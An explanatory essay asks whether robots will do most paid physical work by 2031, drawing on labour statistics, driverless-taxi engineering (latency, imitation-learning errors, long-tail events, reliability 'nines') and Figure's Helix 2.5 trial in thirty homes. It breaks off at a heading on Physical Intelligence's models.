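# Will robots take over most physical work within a few years? The evidence, and what driverless taxis show

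## What the claim says and what it would take

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* defines a robot as an engineered object that can sense itself or its surroundings and act physically on the world. Driverless cars, drones and the welding arms in a car plant all meet that definition. Car factories began using robotic arms in the early 1960s, and for most of the time since then robots have stayed in factories, repeating fixed movements behind safety fences. In recent years engineers have begun to run robots on neural networks, programs that learn from examples and are in the same broad family as those behind chatbots. Some people now expect such robots to do most physical work within a few years, while others expect that to take decades.

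### A version that evidence can settle

The claim that robots will soon take over most physical work is too vague to test, because nearly every word in it can be read in different ways. A stricter version is that by the end of 2031, about five years from now, machines will do more than half of the hours of physical work that people do for pay today. Physical work here means paid work whose main tasks require moving, handling, operating or repairing things in person. This includes the work of bricklayers, cooks, truck drivers and care-home aides, but not that of accountants.

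The baseline is the hours people work now, so work that machines already do does not count towards the half. Combine harvesters and dishwashers, for example, took over a great deal of labour long ago, and that labour is no longer part of anyone's paid hours.

A machine has taken over an hour of work only if nobody has to spend that hour at the controls. A faster forklift doesn't meet this test because it still needs a driver. Neither does teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot's movements from a distance, because that person still works the hour, even if from another building or country. If one person looks after ten robots from a screen, the machines have taken over roughly nine-tenths of the hours.

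Counting hours also helps to separate the automation of tasks from displacement, in which machines do work that people were paid to do and employers need fewer people for it. If a hospital buys a self-driving cart to carry linen between floors, and its porters spend the time saved on moving patients, the hospital has automated a task without displacing anyone. If robots did half the tasks in every physical job, the claim would be true even if no occupation had disappeared. The effect on employment would depend on how much more work people then wanted done.

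The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Employment Projections* (2026), argues from the historical record that technology tends to change occupations gradually. Each occupation combines many tasks, employers need time to work out how to use a new tool, and the tool may change the mix of tasks without changing demand for the occupation. This is good evidence about ordinary technical change but weaker evidence about a sudden jump in what robots can do. The bureau assumes progress at the historical pace and warns that its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if technology moved much faster.

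### Four conditions

For machines to do half the hours, robots have to be able to do the tasks (capability), do them well enough for people to leave them alone (reliability), exist in sufficient numbers (supply) and go to work in place of people (adoption). Each condition applies to the hours that remain after the one before it, so the fractions multiply:

share of hours done by machines = *c* × *r* × *s* × *a*

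Here *c* is the fraction of today's physical hours spent on tasks robots can do. Of those hours, *r* is the fraction a robot can do with no one standing by. Of those unattended hours, *s* is the fraction for which enough robots exist, and *a* is the fraction of the hours still left in which employers actually use them. The product can exceed one half only if every factor does, and if all four are equal, each has to exceed 84%. If robots could do 80% of the hours, and 80% of those unattended, the share would already be down to 64% before accounting for supply and adoption. Much of the evidence people cite concerns a single factor. For example, a video of a robot folding a shirt is mainly evidence about capability.

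A robot would need a wide range of abilities to take over most physical jobs, because most of them mix different tasks. *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024) reports that 78% of installation, maintenance and repair workers have to crouch, kneel or take up other low postures "occasionally", meaning for between 2% and a third of the working day. 67% have to reach overhead occasionally, and 72% have to do fine work with their fingers occasionally. Among construction workers, 91% spend some time outdoors. If a machine can do the main task of such a job but cannot crawl under the sink, the employer still needs a person, unless somebody reorganises the work so that one plumber does the crawling for several sites.

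Small error rates add up over a job with many steps. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a twenty-step job without help in only 82% of attempts. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure, which range from a few lost seconds for a dropped towel to a catastrophe for a dropped patient.

Supply and adoption depend much less on software. Someone has to make the motors, gearboxes and hands. Then an employer has to find the robot cheaper or easier than the worker, rearrange the site around it, and satisfy insurers and regulators. All of this has to happen within the same five years.

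### How much physical work there is

Official statistics sort workers by occupation, so any total for physical work depends on which occupations count as physical. In *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 155.5 million US jobs in May 2025. Farming, construction, repair, production (mostly factory work), and transport and material moving are clearly physical. Based on the shares in the bureau's *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026), these groups make up 22.6% of jobs, or about 35 million.

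That total leaves out many people who work with their hands. Home health and personal care aides are the largest occupation in the country, at 4.3 million, and another 3.9 million people work in fast food and at food counters. Adding food service, cleaning, personal care, healthcare support and protective services such as policing and firefighting brings the share to 43.9%, or about 68 million jobs.

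These counts omit the self-employed, private households and most farms. Using the wider base of 170 million jobs in 2024 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group* raises the narrow total to 38 million and the broad total to 74 million, but hardly changes the percentages.

Another way to classify jobs is by what they require of the worker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' factsheet *Strength levels* reports that in 2025, 30.3% of workers had sedentary jobs, 33.7% had jobs needing light strength, 29.1% medium, 6.2% heavy and 0.7% very heavy. The Bureau's *May the (Labor) Force be with You* (2026) includes a much broader measure: nearly all workers have jobs that require gross manipulation, which is grasping and holding things with the hands.

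| What counts as physical work | Share of US workers |
|---|---|
| Farm, construction, repair, production and transport occupations | 22.6% |
| Jobs that need medium strength or more | 36.0% |
| The occupations in the top row plus food service, cleaning, personal care, healthcare support and protective service | 43.9% |
| All jobs above the sedentary level | 69.7% |
| Jobs that require gross manipulation | over 99.5% |

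The strength a job requires is a poor guide to how hard it would be for a robot. A veterinary assistant who lifts a 30-pound bag of dog food for a few minutes a day is in the medium class, while most dental assistants, waiters and laundry workers are in the light class with schoolteachers. Motors can easily supply force, but a machine may lack the ability of a waiter or laundry worker to handle soft, slippery or unfamiliar things in a crowded room. The broad occupational count, 43.9%, therefore comes closest to the definition of physical work above. It is still rough, because it includes some supervisors who rarely lift anything and excludes nurses, who often do.

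These are counts of workers, but the claim is about hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *On average, workers spent 44.9 percent of the workday sitting in 2025* (2026) measures time, and reports that the average worker was on their feet for the other 55.1% of the day. But time on one's feet doesn't measure physical work either, because it includes teaching at a whiteboard and excludes driving a truck. If people in physical jobs work average hours, the US half of the claim means machines doing the work that about 18 million people do now on the narrow count, or 34 million on the broad one.

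The world total is much less certain. UN News (2026) reported a projection of 186 million unemployed people for 2026, a rate of 4.9%, which implies that about 3.6 billion people have work. At the US shares, between 0.8 and 1.6 billion of them would do physical work. Even at the low figure, robots would have to do the work of 400 million people to take over half of it. The true number of physical workers is almost certainly higher, because farming accounts for less than 1% of jobs in the United States but a far larger share in poor countries.

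### The robots that exist now

The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China. A robot that worked at human speed around the clock and never broke down would do the work of about four people on 40-hour weeks, so doing the work of 400 million people would take around 100 million such robots.

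Even factories have far more workers than robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) puts the world average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea has the highest density of any country, at 1,066 per 10,000, or about one robot for every nine employees.

Most of the five million are scripted, although the federation does not count scripted robots separately. It uses the international standard definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", which a machine can meet without perceiving anything around it. A scripted robot repeats a sequence of positions that an engineer has programmed once, and the production line delivers every part to the same spot in the same orientation. If a part is a hand's width out of place, the gripper misses it. Many arms now have a camera or a force sensor that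 corrects for small shifts, so there is no sharp line between scripted robots and those that respond to their surroundings, but these arms still rely mainly on the factory to keep conditions predictable.

A robot that perceives and decides has to cope with more of that unpredictability itself. It runs a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and moving, at a rate measured in cycles per second, or hertz. At 10 hertz, the robot chooses a new movement every tenth of a second, and in that time an arm moving at one metre per second travels 10 centimetres. A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Engineers wrote the policy by hand in older robots, but in most recent ones it is a neural network.

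A robot foundation model is a policy that developers train on large and varied data, from many tasks and often many kinds of robot, and then adapt to a particular job. They hope for transfer, meaning that the robot can perform a task it has learned with new objects or in a new place. Researchers call transfer "zero-shot" when it requires no extra training there. Transfer matters to the claim because most physical work takes place in unconstrained settings, such as kitchens, building sites and other people's homes, which nobody has arranged for a robot and where people and objects can behave in unplanned ways. A robot that needed weeks of new training for each kitchen would never be used in most of them.

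Stanford University stresses one obstacle, the shortage of training data. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, most of which already existed on the internet. The largest robot datasets in its comparison hold about a million episodes, each a record of what one robot saw and did during one task. Its two examples are research collections from 2023 and 2024, so the comparison leaves out whatever companies have since gathered in private. Even so, somebody has to produce each recording. For humanoid robots, that usually means a person teleoperating the robot, or operating it remotely, while it records the movements. Because robots can be teleoperated, a film of one at work proves little until the viewer knows whether somebody off camera was moving its arms.

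### From driver assistance to an empty driver's seat

Driving has the most settled vocabulary for how much a machine does alone. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 system handles either the steering or the speed. A Level 2 system handles both, but the person has to watch the road constantly and correct mistakes. Levels 0 to 2 all count as driver assistance, whatever the manufacturer calls them.

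At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the person may look away, but must take the wheel when the system signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over. Within its operating domain (the places, roads, speeds and weather it was designed for), it either handles the situation or brings itself safely to a stop. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are Level 4 cars that carry passengers with no driver or safety monitor on board. A Level 5 car would have no limits on where or when it could drive itself.

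The numbered steps are far from equal in size. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. An attentive owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to grab the wheel about once a month, and may well tell friends that the car practically drives itself. In a taxi that covers 50,000 miles a year with nobody at the wheel, the same software would make 50 dangerous mistakes a year that no one on board could correct. Good driver assistance is therefore weak evidence that a car can do without a driver. Likewise, a warehouse arm's success with an attendant beside it is weak evidence that it can work without one.

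A Level 4 car may still rely on remote assistance, in which a worker elsewhere responds to the car's requests for help or suggests a path while the car controls its own movements. How much human labor driverless taxis save depends on how many cars each of these workers can look after.

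## Why driving on public roads is hard to automate

A truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, an early car from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, took Andrej Karpathy on a faultless trip around Palo Alto. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described both demonstrations to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He had thought in 2014 that the technology was very close, but driverless taxis did not carry the public in large numbers until the 2020s. Some reasons for the delay apply to any robot, and others only to roads.

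### One decision, step by step

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling down a residential street at 30 mph when a man steps out from behind a parked van. The car first has to detect him. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes three kinds of sensor. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar measures shapes and distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust.

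The car also has to determine its exact location. Waymo's cars carry a detailed map, made in advance, and use it alongside their sensors. Because the map already contains the lanes and crossings, the onboard computer can use its processing power for whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign or a man in the road.

The man might stop, step back or keep walking, and a driver coming the other way might swerve. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one neural network predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car, such as braking in its lane or braking and moving left. A separate program checks the proposed path against traffic law and the limits of physics, and can reject it. The car then steers and brakes to follow the path. It has to repeat all this many times a second, because the man's next step may make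 the last plan wrong.

### What a delay costs

A chatbot can spend a minute on a hard question because the question stays the same. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) points out that robots cannot do this, because the world keeps changing while they compute. During a half-second delay, a car travels 6.7 metres at 30 mph, or 14.5 metres at 65 mph, before it starts braking.

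The total stopping distance also includes the braking distance, *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the rate of slowing. At 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 60 metres from 65 mph. If the man is 13 metres away, a car travelling at 30 mph stops just in front of him if it brakes at once, but hits him at about 21 mph if it brakes half a second later. Human drivers usually take a second or more to react to something unexpected, so half a second would be fast for a person.

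Large AI models can take longer than that. Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), writes a short line of reasoning before it produces each path. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that it took 717 milliseconds per decision, or 1.4 decisions a second, on a powerful workstation processor. Writing the reasoning, only about 16 fragments of text, took 272 of those milliseconds. The researchers then cut the total to 151 milliseconds, partly by reusing calculations from earlier video frames and drafting the reasoning in blocks. The accuracy of the planned paths barely changed.

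| Delay before braking | Distance lost at 30 mph | Total to stop from 30 mph | Distance lost at 65 mph | Total to stop from 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.151 s (Alpamayo 1.5, sped up) | 2.0 m | 15 m | 4.4 m | 65 m |
| 0.5 s | 6.7 m | 20 m | 14.5 m | 75 m |
| 0.717 s (Alpamayo 1.5, original) | 9.6 m | 22 m | 20.8 m | 81 m |

The figures in the table are for a man who appears just as the computer starts a new decision. If he appears a moment later, and the computer finishes each decision before starting the next, the delay can almost double.

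### Slow reasoning and fast control

Designers still want large models in cars and robots because they cope best with unusual scenes. One solution is to pair a large, slow model with a small, fast one. In Figure's *Helix*, which controls a humanoid robot's upper body, a model with 7 billion parameters takes in camera images and a plain-language command. It updates a numerical summary of what the robot should do seven to nine times a second. A second model, nearly ninety times smaller, combines the latest summary with fresh images and moves the arms, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. If a cup starts to slip, the smaller model can adjust the grip without waiting for the next summary. The summary is always slightly out of date, so Figure built the same delay into the training.

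Another solution is for the model to plan a batch of movements at once, covering perhaps the next second, which the robot carries out one by one. In many earlier systems, the arm paused between batches while the model computed the next. Black and colleagues had the model start on the next batch while the robot was still moving. Their method treats the movements the robot will make in the meantime as fixed and fits the new ones smoothly onto them. With it, a pair of robot arms could strike a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds. *Pixel* (2026), a system for robots that move around and handle objects, uses a version of this method.

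The drawback is that movements already under way don't account for anything that has happened since the model last received sensor data. *FASTER* (2026) argues that research on these batches of movements has concentrated on smooth motion and often overlooked how quickly a robot reacts. A slow reaction matters little when a robot is holding a match in a quiet room, but a car at 65 mph travels nearly nine metres in 300 milliseconds.

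Driving companies have settled on similar compromises. Waymo found models that combine vision and language "too slow for real-time control", so it uses a fast network to process the sensor data and a slower model, trained with Google's Gemini, to give hints about unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for instance, the slower model can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane beside the fire is clear. Waymo also trains small models to imitate its largest ones, which are too big to run in a car. In *AUGUstus* (2026), the model produces the path before the explanation during training, so it can skip the explanation on the road.

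Companies disagree about how far to simplify driving software. Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, favour a single network that turns raw sensor data into driving commands. A Waymo executive said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes a good case that both sides exaggerate the difference, since Waymo also trains its networks together and Wayve has a separate safety component.

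Engineers can therefore work around delay, but the workarounds mean that cars and robots benefit indirectly from progress in the largest AI models. They run either a smaller model trained to imitate a large one or a faster program that occasionally uses a large model's output for guidance.

### How small errors grow

Developers often begin by recording people doing a task and training a network to make the same movements in the same circumstances. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back from it. When the trained car makes a small steering error, it ends up in a position slightly unlike anything in its training data. It is then likely to make a larger error, which takes it even further from that data.

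Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how mistakes can accumulate when a policy learns by imitating a human. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step while it stays in situations the human visited. If mistakes had no after-effects, a task of *T* steps would contain *Tε* of them on average. But one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations in which every later step may go wrong too, so the average can grow with *T*²*ε*. At ten steps a second, ten seconds of driving is a hundred steps. With a mistake rate of one in a thousand, the first formula gives 0.1 mistakes over that time and the second allows up to 10.

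Errors can build up faster in movement than in text. A language model can reproduce a word exactly, but a steering angle can always be wrong by a fraction of a degree. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for some control problems the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the machine would settle down on its own after a disturbance. Good demonstrations do not show how the machine responds to corrections, and a correction that steadies one machine can destabilise another that looks identical in the data. This result is a worst case, and it applies to simple policies trained only on demonstrations.

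*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that planning movements in batches can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the machine is stable by itself. If it isn't, developers can disturb the demonstrator's movements so that the recordings include recoveries. Ross and colleagues ran the policy, recorded what an expert would have done in the situations it reached, and retrained it on the old and new data together. They tested this method on a car-racing video game, among other tasks.

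Waymo now does something similar on a very large scale. Its software flags poor driving by its cars, and the company generates better alternatives and trains on those. It also trains the driving software in simulation, with rewards and penalties. Both methods require many examples of the machine's own mistakes, which a company with a large fleet and a good simulator can collect far more easily than one with a few dozen robots in kitchens.

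### The long tail and other road users

A fleet can only collect mistakes in situations it has met, and driving has a long tail of situations that are each rare but together occur often. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving records for such situations. An automatic filter kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers cut that to about 0.03%, or one mile in 3,000. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles. The situations include roadworks, animals and furniture on the road, vehicles cutting in, a scooter falling over in front of the car, and a flock of birds in the way. The share depends on what the researchers counted as unusual, and a competent driver could handle most of these situations.

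Some dangerous situations are far rarer. An event that happens once in ten million miles has a better than even chance of being absent from 6.39 million miles of records. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to jackpot-winning lottery tickets, which matter most but are unlikely to turn up in a sample. But a large fleet will meet such rare events on the road. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer quoted in strangecosmos's *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, said that the fleet encounters once-in-a-lifetime events every week or month. That is plausible, because a person who drives 12,000 miles a year for fifty years covers 600,000 miles, and Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week.

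The optimistic reply is that a car no longer needs to have seen every situation. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the past decade had gone into basic perception and common sense, which large AI models now provide ready-made. But Karpathy thought these models still had many gaps, and said he did not know how much really came ready-made. The burning vehicle supports Patel's view, since a model can learn what fire means from the internet without having driven past one. However, the example doesn't show how often such knowledge will be right, or whether the model will use it in time.

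People on the road also respond to what the car does. If it edges forward to merge, the driver behind may slow down to let it in or speed up to close the gap, so the car cannot predict that driver's behaviour without taking its own plan into account. This makes testing harder. When engineers replay a recording of real traffic and change what the car does, the other vehicles still move as they did in the recording. Waymo therefore uses simulations in which the other road users react. These are more realistic, but their accuracy depends on how well they model human behaviour.

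### When stopping is not safe

Many robots can simply stop when they meet a situation they cannot handle. If a warehouse arm loses track of a parcel, it can freeze until an attendant comes, and usually only time is lost. An employer can therefore use a fairly unreliable arm, as long as it reliably detects when something has gone wrong.

Stopping on a road can create a new danger. A car that halts in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that halts in a narrow street may block an ambulance. To pull over instead, the car has to keep driving well for several more seconds while it finds a free space and perhaps crosses a lane of traffic, using the same sensors and software that have just run into difficulty.

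Stopping works even worse when many cars do it at once. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, considers a power cut that puts out all the traffic lights in a city. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars cope, 20 cars are in trouble at once. Cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same time, unlike human drivers, whose mistakes and timing vary.

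Some other robots can't simply stop either. A humanoid robot has to keep its balance, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a neural network that runs 1,000 times a second to do this. A robot lifting a patient or carrying hot oil has to finish the movement safely. Machines with a stable base and a harmless load are easier to stop safely.

### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the slow progress from demonstration to product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. In his view, every nine takes the same amount of work, and a demonstration shows only the first. He told Patel that Tesla had gained perhaps two or three nines during his five years there.

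Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* makes the same point about the effort and estimates how reliable human drivers are. Americans have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal error in ten billion decisions, or ten nines of reliability. The figure of 100 is a guess, and most bad decisions kill nobody, so the total number of nines means little. But cutting failures tenfold adds one nine whether one counts failures per decision or per mile.

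Karpathy's march of nines, the claim that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, is based on his memory of one company. Two or three nines in five years could mean anything from 20 to 30 months for each. He doesn't explain why the work should stay the same. Kevin Kelly offers part of an explanation on his blog, The Technium. He writes that in computer services, going from 99.9% to 99.99% requires new layers of backup and monitoring, and even a new organisation. That explains why each nine needs something new, but not why each should take the same amount of work.

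Whether Karpathy's rule holds depends on how common each kind of failure is. Suppose engineers remove one kind at a time, starting with the most common. If each kind is half as common as the one before, every three or four fixes cut the remaining failures tenfold, and the rule holds. If instead the second kind is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth and the tenth a hundredth, the failures left after *K* fixes are roughly proportional to 1/*K*, and each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the last.

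There is some reason to fear the second pattern. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warned that if there are enough different rare surprises, driving until something fails and then fixing it may never make a car acceptably safe. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found a pattern of this general type in the riskiest moments of both human and automated driving. However, it measured how extreme the behaviour was, not how many kinds of failure engineers have to fix.

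A fleet of fixed size also needs ten times as long to encounter a failure that is ten times rarer. Simulation offsets some of this, and so does fleet growth. Waymo's driverless total rose from over 100 million miles in December 2025 to over 200 million in August 2026. A better general model could remove thousands of kinds of failure at once, and the nines would then come faster than Karpathy's rule implies. The rule is a good reason to be unimpressed by demonstrations, but it can't be used to calculate when a robot will be ready.

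How many nines of reliability a job needs depends on the number of steps and how much harm a failure would do. The twenty-step job described earlier succeeds 82% of the time at 99% per step (0.99²⁰, if failures are independent). To raise that to 99%, the robot would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time. If a robot with 99% per step instead notices every failure and can retry the step once with the same odds, only one step in 10,000 fails for good, and it completes 99.8% of jobs. Retrying works for mistakes that can be undone, such as dropping a sock, but not for hitting a cyclist with a car.

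### Driving compared with handling objects

The physical control of a car is fairly simple. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the model's output as a sequence of just two quantities, steering and acceleration. A car should touch nothing but the road. A car two metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, so an error of a few centimetres rarely matters.

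Unlike driving, handling objects requires a robot to control many movements and to touch things. Figure's Helix system controls 35 separate movements in the upper body alone. The force of contact can change abruptly. A finger one millimetre from a glass exerts no force on it, but may break it by moving a few millimetres too far. Friction varies between objects, cloth changes shape, and the hand often hides the object from the camera in the robot's head. Figure has therefore added palm cameras, and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip.

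The robot, though, usually has more time than a driverless car and does less damage when it fails. A two-tonne car at 30 mph has about 180,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a five-kilogram robot arm moving at one metre per second has 2.5 joules.

| | Driving on a road | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities to control | 2 | 35 for Helix's upper body |
| Contact | Only tyres on the road | Constant and hard to predict |
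| Tolerance for error | Centimetres | Often millimetres |
| Typical speed | 13–29 metres per second | About 1 metre per second |
| Cost of a serious error | Injury or death | Usually a dropped or broken object |
| Second attempt | Often impossible | Often possible |

Driving also has an advantage in data. In a talk that strangecosmos quotes, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo pointed out that the company's cars record the human drivers around them, who are doing the task the cars have to learn. A company running laundry robots doesn't get recordings of people folding laundry in the same way.

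A robot that failed to fold one towel in a hundred could still be useful, but a taxi that crashed on one trip in a hundred would quickly be taken off the road. Handling objects therefore often requires less reliability than driving, although the early gains in reliability may be harder to achieve. Some dangerous tasks, such as lifting patients, working on gas pipes or using a power saw near other people, are exceptions because they require both a delicate touch and very high reliability.

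Computers mastered chess before they mastered folding towels, though most people find playing good chess much harder. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to make a computer match an adult at draughts or intelligence tests than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these very hard things without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and feels difficult because humans are not especially good at it.

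The paradox is a useful warning not to judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it feels to a person, but it has limits as an explanation. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, yet neural networks became good at it once researchers had large collections of labelled photographs. Driving is little more than a century old and was hard to automate for decades, although it draws on older abilities such as judging distance and anticipating what others will do. Scarce data, slow computation, unpredictable contact and errors with serious consequences explain more, because engineers can measure each and reduce some. The evolutionary age of a skill never changes, so it cannot explain why machines became good at one ancient skill within a few years and still do poorly at another.

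## Controlled trials of robots that handle objects

A video of a robot folding a towel shows only that it succeeded once. To measure how often it succeeds, testers have to define success in advance, let the robot try many times and count the failures. Luck can strongly affect the result of a small trial. If a robot succeeds in 7 attempts out of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. With 50 attempts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and with 400 it is about five. Large trials are slow and expensive because somebody has to crumple the towels again after every attempt.

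### Thirty rented homes

Figure, the company behind the Helix system, published an unusually large trial in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work in them "without any new training". The robots, 173 cm tall Figure 03 humanoids, ran a new version of the software, Helix 2.5. Their chores were picking up toys in a living room, folding towels and making a bed. A Korean account of the trial, 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), gives the rules and the counts. Figure also ran an otherwise identical version of the system without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour.

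| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Without pretraining | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All 4 towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
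| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The robot got no credit for part of a chore. If it folded a towel and missed the basket, the attempt failed, and so did any attempt in which a person had to step in for safety. (Figure's own text gives the lower total as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8%.)

Figure calls the results "zero-shot", which is true of the homes and objects but not of the chores, because its engineers had trained the robot on all three elsewhere. They produced a separate version of the network for each chore and used it unchanged in all 30 homes. They collected no data in those homes beforehand and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the training data for the chores, using an AI model and then human reviewers to check for overlap. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were those already in each home. The trial therefore tested whether a robot that had learned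 to make beds could make an unfamiliar one, but not whether it could work out how to do so on request without that training.

The Chinese outlet Zhidx (智东西) reports in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) that Figure ran the comparison blind, which usually means the people judging an attempt don't know which version of the software is in control. Blinding matters most when two versions perform about equally well. Here one version failed eleven times out of twelve, so an attentive judge could probably guess which one was in control, and the strict definition of success does more than blinding to protect the result.

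The robots were slow at some tasks. In the video that 智东西 describes, one robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, which a person could do in about one minute. The rules would have allowed the robot twelve minutes to fold them.

A robot's success rate is lower for a whole chore than for each object in it. If failures were independent, a robot that finishes four towels 62% of the time would succeed with each towel about 89% of the time, and one that clears 14 toys 40% of the time would succeed with each toy about 94% of the time. Figure's rival Sunday Robotics, a home-robot company, reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding a single garment, or 99.1%, according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet GeekPark (极客公园). At that rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row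 about 96% of the time, far above Figure's 62% for four towels. This comparison is rough and can't show which robot is better, because the garments and settings differed, but it does show that 56% is not the limit for every kind of folding.

Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, responded to the trial by defining useful work as generalisation plus reliability, and pointing out that the robot had failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems at another company, argued that a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place, so Figure's results show that robots trained by imitation don't generalise at all. His definition is too strict to be useful, because it would treat a robot that succeeds 99% of the time in strange homes the same as one that never succeeds. Zhao's point is harder to answer, because if success at each chore were independent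 of the others, a robot asked to do all three in one visit would finish them all about one time in six.

Figure also chose the chores, the homes and when to publish. Mistakes in all three chores are harmless and easy to undo. GeekPark's reporter thought the rented homes looked much like 30 well-lit show homes. A buyer cannot learn from the trial how the robot would manage a greasy pan, a toddler underfoot or an eight-hour shift. The trial is good evidence of transfer for three tasks, but testing thirty more tasks chosen by someone else would give much better evidence about physical work in general.

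### How much pretraining helps

The gap between 8% and 56% shows that pretraining on human behaviour is far better than no pretraining. The weaker version started from random numbers, so it had to learn everything, including how to see, from the examples of the three chores, and almost any sensible pretraining would have helped it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that pretraining on human behaviour is better than alternatives such as starting from a model already trained on images and text from the internet, as Figure's previous system, Helix 02, did. Figure says that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02 with half as much data on a chore, although Helix 02 had the advantage of training in the place where it was tested.

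Toyota Research Institute had made a more careful comparison in 2025, in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Its researchers pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of robot data from many tasks, adapted them to particular tasks, and compared them with policies trained on a single task. They recorded about 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The real attempts were in random order, and the people running them didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. The pretrained policies succeeded more often, coped better when conditions changed, and could learn a new task with a third to a fifth as much data. The institute, which Toyota owns, develops robots itself, but it designed the study to detect modest differences and found some. With this study, the evidence that pretraining helps is much stronger than it would be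 from Figure's trial alone.

Figure makes the bolder claim that robots will now improve predictably as their developers add data. It pretrained four models on datasets of increasing size, the largest eight times the smallest, and kept everything else the same. With each doubling of the data, the models got better at predicting the next movement in recordings they hadn't seen. Figure used the three smaller models to predict the error of the largest to within 0.54% of the range over which the error had changed. Language models improve with similar regularity, which their developers have used to justify spending billions on larger ones. Figure has initially committed $3.5 billion to computing.

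But the error in predicting a movement doesn't measure how often a robot finishes a chore. A small drop in error could turn many near misses into successes, or hardly any. The published curve covers three doublings of data, and it doesn't show how many more would be needed to raise the completion rate from 56% to 99%.

### Physical Intelligence's models

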